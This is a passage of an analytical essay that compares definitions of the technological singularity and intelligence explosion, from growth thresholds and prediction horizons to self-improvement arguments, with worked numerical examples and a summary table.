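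If the strong singularity never happens in the real world, the predicted date must refer to something else. Kendiukhov describes this other event as a phase transition after which further forecasts are impossible, and says that the model characterises it only qualitatively, so the model gives a precise date for a vaguely described event. Ord avoids this problem by using "singularity" only for a vertical asymptote in a model, not for a historical event.

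### Infinite speed at a finite level

Jafari and colleagues define two kinds of singularity. Capability can go to infinity by a finite date, or it can approach a finite level while its rate of change becomes infinite, which they call a gradient singularity.

The second way includes cases that hardly anyone would call a singularity. If capability is 1.01 − 0.01√(1 − t), with t in years, it rises by only 1 per cent in the first year, from 1 to 1.01, but its speed becomes infinite at the end of that year. A loss also counts, because the formal definition uses the size of the speed and ignores its direction. A system whose capability was 5 + √(1 − t) would fall from 6 to 5 and still meet the definition.

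Measurements could not establish an infinite speed, because researchers test systems on particular dates, and the change between two tests divided by the time between them is always finite. Benchmark results also jump when a laboratory releases a better model, so if a jump counted as infinite speed, every such release would be a singularity. Jafari and colleagues assume that capability changes continuously, without jumps, but they calculate it from benchmark losses, which they allow to jump.

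The definition is meant to support safety rules. Jafari and colleagues propose controls, such as limits on power, that would keep growth from meeting the blow-up condition. Capping the growth rate at 1,000 per cent a year, compounded continuously, would prevent blow-up but still allow capability to rise 22,000-fold in a year. They also describe controls that keep capability below a chosen level. These would give more protection, but they require choosing a number, which a definition based on infinity was supposed to avoid.

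### Thresholds

A threshold, such as the 30 per cent annual growth in world output that Davidson called explosive, is easier to check. But economists have no theoretical reason to choose 30 per cent, and Nordhaus used 20 per cent to date his singularity. In a comment on the Princeton CITP essay, Paul Christiano suggested that most people would count a very large rise in growth rates as a singularity, and mentioned 10 and 100 per cent a year.

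The shape of growth determines how much the number matters. The table compares Roodman's hyperbola, without its random shocks, with a Type I explosion in which the growth rate doubles every 35 years, as in the model where machines produce goods but do no research.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Hyperbola with p = 1.55: years left until infinity | Type I explosion: years since growth passed 10% |
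| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 19 | 0 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 10 | 33 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 7 | 51 |
| 100% | 1 year | 2.6 | 100 |

Hyperbolic growth passes all four thresholds within 17 years. The Type I explosion takes a century to pass them, so two forecasters using the same model could give dates decades apart if they chose different thresholds.

The definition also covers only part of what people mean by "singularity". In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, growth passes 30 per cent because AI workers are cheap, although they are no more intelligent than people. That would be accelerating change on an unprecedented scale, but without superintelligence.

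A threshold for research speed would be closer to Good's feedback loop. For example, the singularity could be defined as the point when AI research progresses at ten times its former pace, but this depends on what "pace" means. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, distinguishes absolute growth, the amount added each year, from relative growth, the percentage added. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the absolute gain per year becomes ten times as large in just over two years. An absolute definition would therefore be trivial, because growth at a constant rate would meet it. If "pace" means relative growth, efficiency would have to triple ten times a year, an increase of about 59,000-fold.

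A laboratory might also speed up research by hiring more people and buying more chips. To exclude this, the definition would have to require that AI caused the speedup. Researchers would then need to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI, which they cannot observe.

Following Eden and colleagues, Thorstad defines a singularity hypothesis as having three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In his version, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, which must keep growing at an accelerating rate until the agents are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's future.

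This excludes short bursts of progress and explains why Thorstad thinks the hypothesis needs unusually strong evidence. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

The phrase "orders of magnitude more intelligent" is imprecise because the multiple depends on how intelligence is measured. Thorstad cites Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. In chess, a program with an Elo rating of 4,000 would have a thousand times the strength of a champion rated 2,800, but its rating would be only 43 per cent higher. Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent concept because he wants to challenge the growth assumptions instead. This is reasonable in an argument against the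 hypothesis, but testing the hypothesis requires a measure of intelligence.

Some other definitions depend on a change in the shape of growth, which can be detected in data. By these definitions, singularities have already happened. Sandberg observes that Hanson's growth modes imply several past singularities if the term means a shift to a new form of organisation. If it means the point when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, physics had its singularity in about 1925, according to D. J. LePoire's analysis of the subject's history, which Sandberg describes. Neither result helps to test a prediction about superhuman machines.

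### A limit on prediction

Vinge's idea that we cannot see past the singularity is still in use. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic writes that fully automated AI research would take us into "a nearly-impossible-to-forecast future".

This definition is incomplete until someone specifies what people are trying to predict, how far ahead, and how large an error they can tolerate. Otherwise it is too easy to satisfy, since nobody can reliably predict a coin toss or next year's share prices. Superhuman ability also does not make everything unpredictable. Someone playing a strong chess program can confidently predict that it will win, even though they cannot predict its moves.

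Sandberg's survey includes one attempt at a mathematical version. Hamacher objected that the models discussed by Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil ignored competition, coordination and the allocation of resources, and proposed a cobweb model of a market instead. In such a model, producers respond to the latest price, and their response changes the next one:

p_(t+1) = D(q_t) and q_(t+1) = S^(−1)(p_(t+1))

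Here q is the quantity on sale and p its price. D gives the price buyers will pay for that quantity, and S^(−1) gives the quantity producers then supply at that price. For example, a large harvest lowers the price of wheat, so farmers plant less. The next harvest is small, the price rises, and they plant more. If each swing is half as large as the last, a surplus of 8 tonnes leads to a shortage of 4, then a surplus of 2, and the market settles. With other supply and demand curves, the market can become chaotic. It then never settles or repeats, and small errors in a forecaster's starting figures grow exponentially.

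The average rate at which these errors grow is the Lyapunov exponent, and it determines how far ahead a forecast can reach:

prediction horizon = ln(tolerable error / initial error) / Lyapunov exponent

If errors double every season, a forecaster who starts with an error of 0.1 per cent and can tolerate 10 per cent can forecast 6.6 seasons ahead. Reducing the initial error by a factor of a thousand would add only about ten seasons.

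This version is precise, and economists could in principle estimate the horizon from market data, but it doesn't describe Vinge's singularity. The horizon in this example is always 6.6 seasons away, so it moves forward with the forecaster, whereas Vinge's lies at a particular point in history. When Hamacher changed the model to imitate new products replacing old ones, a prediction horizon became more likely. This result connects unpredictability with innovation, but not with superhuman intelligence.

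The horizon would stay at a fixed date, t*, if errors grew ever faster as that date approached. If their growth rate is 2/(t* − t), for example, an error grows a hundredfold by the time a tenth of the wait until t* remains. A forecaster who can tolerate that much growth can see 45 years ahead when t* is 50 years away and nine years ahead when it is ten years away, but never past t*.

That would express Vinge's idea mathematically without requiring any measure of intelligence to become infinite. Forecasters could test it by checking whether their forecasting range shrank in this way. But they would have to choose which questions to forecast, and a finite record could not show that the range would shrink to zero.

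### The arrival of superhuman AI

Kendiukhov's weak singularity is an event, but it is hard to decide whether it has happened. Calculators surpassed people at arithmetic long ago, so surpassing people at one task is not enough. If machines had to surpass people at everything, as Good's ultraintelligent machine does, a single weakness could postpone the event indefinitely. A fixed list of tasks avoids both problems and makes the definition testable, but the date then depends on which tasks are listed.

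In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) defines three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The last definition is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether to compare differences or ratios. If a mouse scores 1 on some scale and the most intelligent person scores 100, AI++ must score at least 199 using differences, or at least 10,000 using ratios.

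Chalmers notes that if his argument for an intelligence explosion works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of that measure. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence, so the precision of his conclusion depends on those intuitions.

Chalmers also offers a version that doesn't require a measure of intelligence. It uses a capacity, G, such as programming ability, for which every increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with more G. If people can build a system 1.1 times as good at programming as they are, that system can build one at least 1.1 times as good as itself. After 49 generations, programming ability is more than a hundred times the human level. The remaining question is whether H, some other capacity that people care about,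 rises with G. Chalmers finds this more plausible for scientific ability than for the capacity to be happy.

This answers the demand for a definite quantity well, because researchers can choose a G that they know how to measure. It also turns a dispute about the meaning of intelligence into the empirical questions of whether G improves itself and whether H follows.

The definition must still specify a level of intelligence that the process has to reach. In one case Chalmers considers, a 10 per cent improvement leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every system builds a better successor, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. If self-improvement alone were enough, this would count as a singularity.

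In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) distinguish the singularity, a hypothetical end state, from the intelligence explosion, the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement, the mechanism. They look for a threshold in the mechanism, using von Neumann's idea of a critical level of complexity. He thought that machines below this level could build only simpler machines, while those above it could each build a more complex one, and the process could become "explosive". This idea is much closer to Good's loop than the remark that Ulam recorded is.

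No single number measures the complexity of a language model, so Zhang and colleagues define the threshold as the ability of a system to obtain and use a sufficiently complete description of whatever part of itself it is improving. They find no evidence that current language models can do this fully. Researchers can investigate this ability without an intelligence scale, but a system could have it without starting an explosion. Zhang and colleagues claim only that it may make sustained self-improvement possible. They also prove that no procedure can always decide whether a change to a program is an improvement.

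The feedback loop itself now attracts much of the attention. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that laboratories and investors are organising around the possibility that the loop is beginning to close, and that one company has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. But this event has no clear date either, because AI systems already do some of the research and there is no agreed share at which the loop counts as closed.

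### Whether to keep the word

Sandberg says that some critics would avoid the term altogether because it has so many meanings. Chalmers keeps it, and extends the schedule of 24, 12, 6 months and so on to include intelligence. Each machine designs a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, so both speed and intelligence become infinite after four years. He accepts that physical limits would prevent this, but argues that a process that came close to those limits would be similar enough for the name to be "not altogether inappropriate".

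The similarity is real if the limits are remote. Suppose speed can rise only about a millionfold, or 20 doublings. When speed reaches that limit, intelligence has risen less than sevenfold, but each generation takes only a minute. After another 53 generations, intelligence reaches a thousand times its original level, less than an hour after it would have become infinite without the limit. But if no generation can take less than a month, the same thousandfold rise takes nine and a half years.

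The resemblance is therefore a matter of degree, and nobody has said how close it must be. Chalmers uses "singularity" for an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite, so he could have used "intelligence explosion" instead.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon chose the narrower term "intelligence explosion" over "singularity" in their 2012 survey *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. The term separates Good's mechanism from a general speed-up of technology or the economy, which many people also call a singularity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also uses the narrower term. Its more than twenty authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

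However, a narrower term is not necessarily more precise. Defining an intelligence explosion still requires a measure of intelligence and a decision about how far and how fast it must rise. Ord points out that many models described in these terms are about efficiency. The narrower term also excludes some predictions that many people would call a singularity, such as AI workers of merely human ability making the economy grow by 30 per cent a year.

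Felten argues that the singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense, because the rate of improvement will never be infinite. But he opens his Princeton CITP essay by describing the singularity as a moment when technological change becomes too rapid for us to understand its implications. That could happen at a finite rate, so his argument does not refute the idea he started with.

Commenters on the essay defined the singularity in different ways. Marcelo Lima took it to be the point at which machines surpass people, however fast they improve afterwards. Michael Morehouse thought it meant a horizon beyond which strange and undefined things happen. Christiano meant a large rise in growth rates. All three definitions are compatible with Felten's point about infinity. Felten left alternative definitions to later posts, but his argument is a sound reason not to infer anything about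 the future from the word's mathematical meaning.

People who want to make a testable claim can state a quantity, a level and a date, with or without the word "singularity". Such a claim covers only part of what the word suggests, as the table shows.

| Definition | Is there a definite quantity? | Could finite data show that it has happened? | Does it match what people claim? | Does it exclude trivial cases? |
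| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine intelligence becomes infinite by a finite date | Only after someone chooses a measure | No | Poorly: few people expect infinity | Yes, unless the infinity comes from the choice of scale |
| Capability changes infinitely fast at a finite level | Yes, a score based on benchmark losses | No | No | No: a 1% gain or a loss can count |
| World output grows by 30% in a year | Yes | Yes | Partly: accelerating change | Yes, if recoveries from disasters don't count |
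| AI research runs at ten times its former pace | Only after someone defines pace | Yes, with an agreed measure | Partly: the feedback, but not its result | Only if pace means relative growth |
| Intelligence accelerates until it causes a historical discontinuity | Yes, but it has no agreed unit | Only with an agreed measure and test of discontinuity | Yes | Yes |
| The future becomes impossible to predict | No | No | Yes: Vinge's prediction horizon | No |
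| A market becomes chaotic | Yes, price and quantity | Approximately | No | No: it could happen in an ordinary market |
| Machines surpass people | Only with a list of tasks | Yes, with such a list | Partly: superintelligence, but not acceleration | Only if the list is broad enough |
| Self-improvement takes a chosen capacity far beyond the human level | Yes, the chosen capacity | Yes, if someone sets the level | Yes, if other important abilities rise with it | Yes, if the level is high enough |
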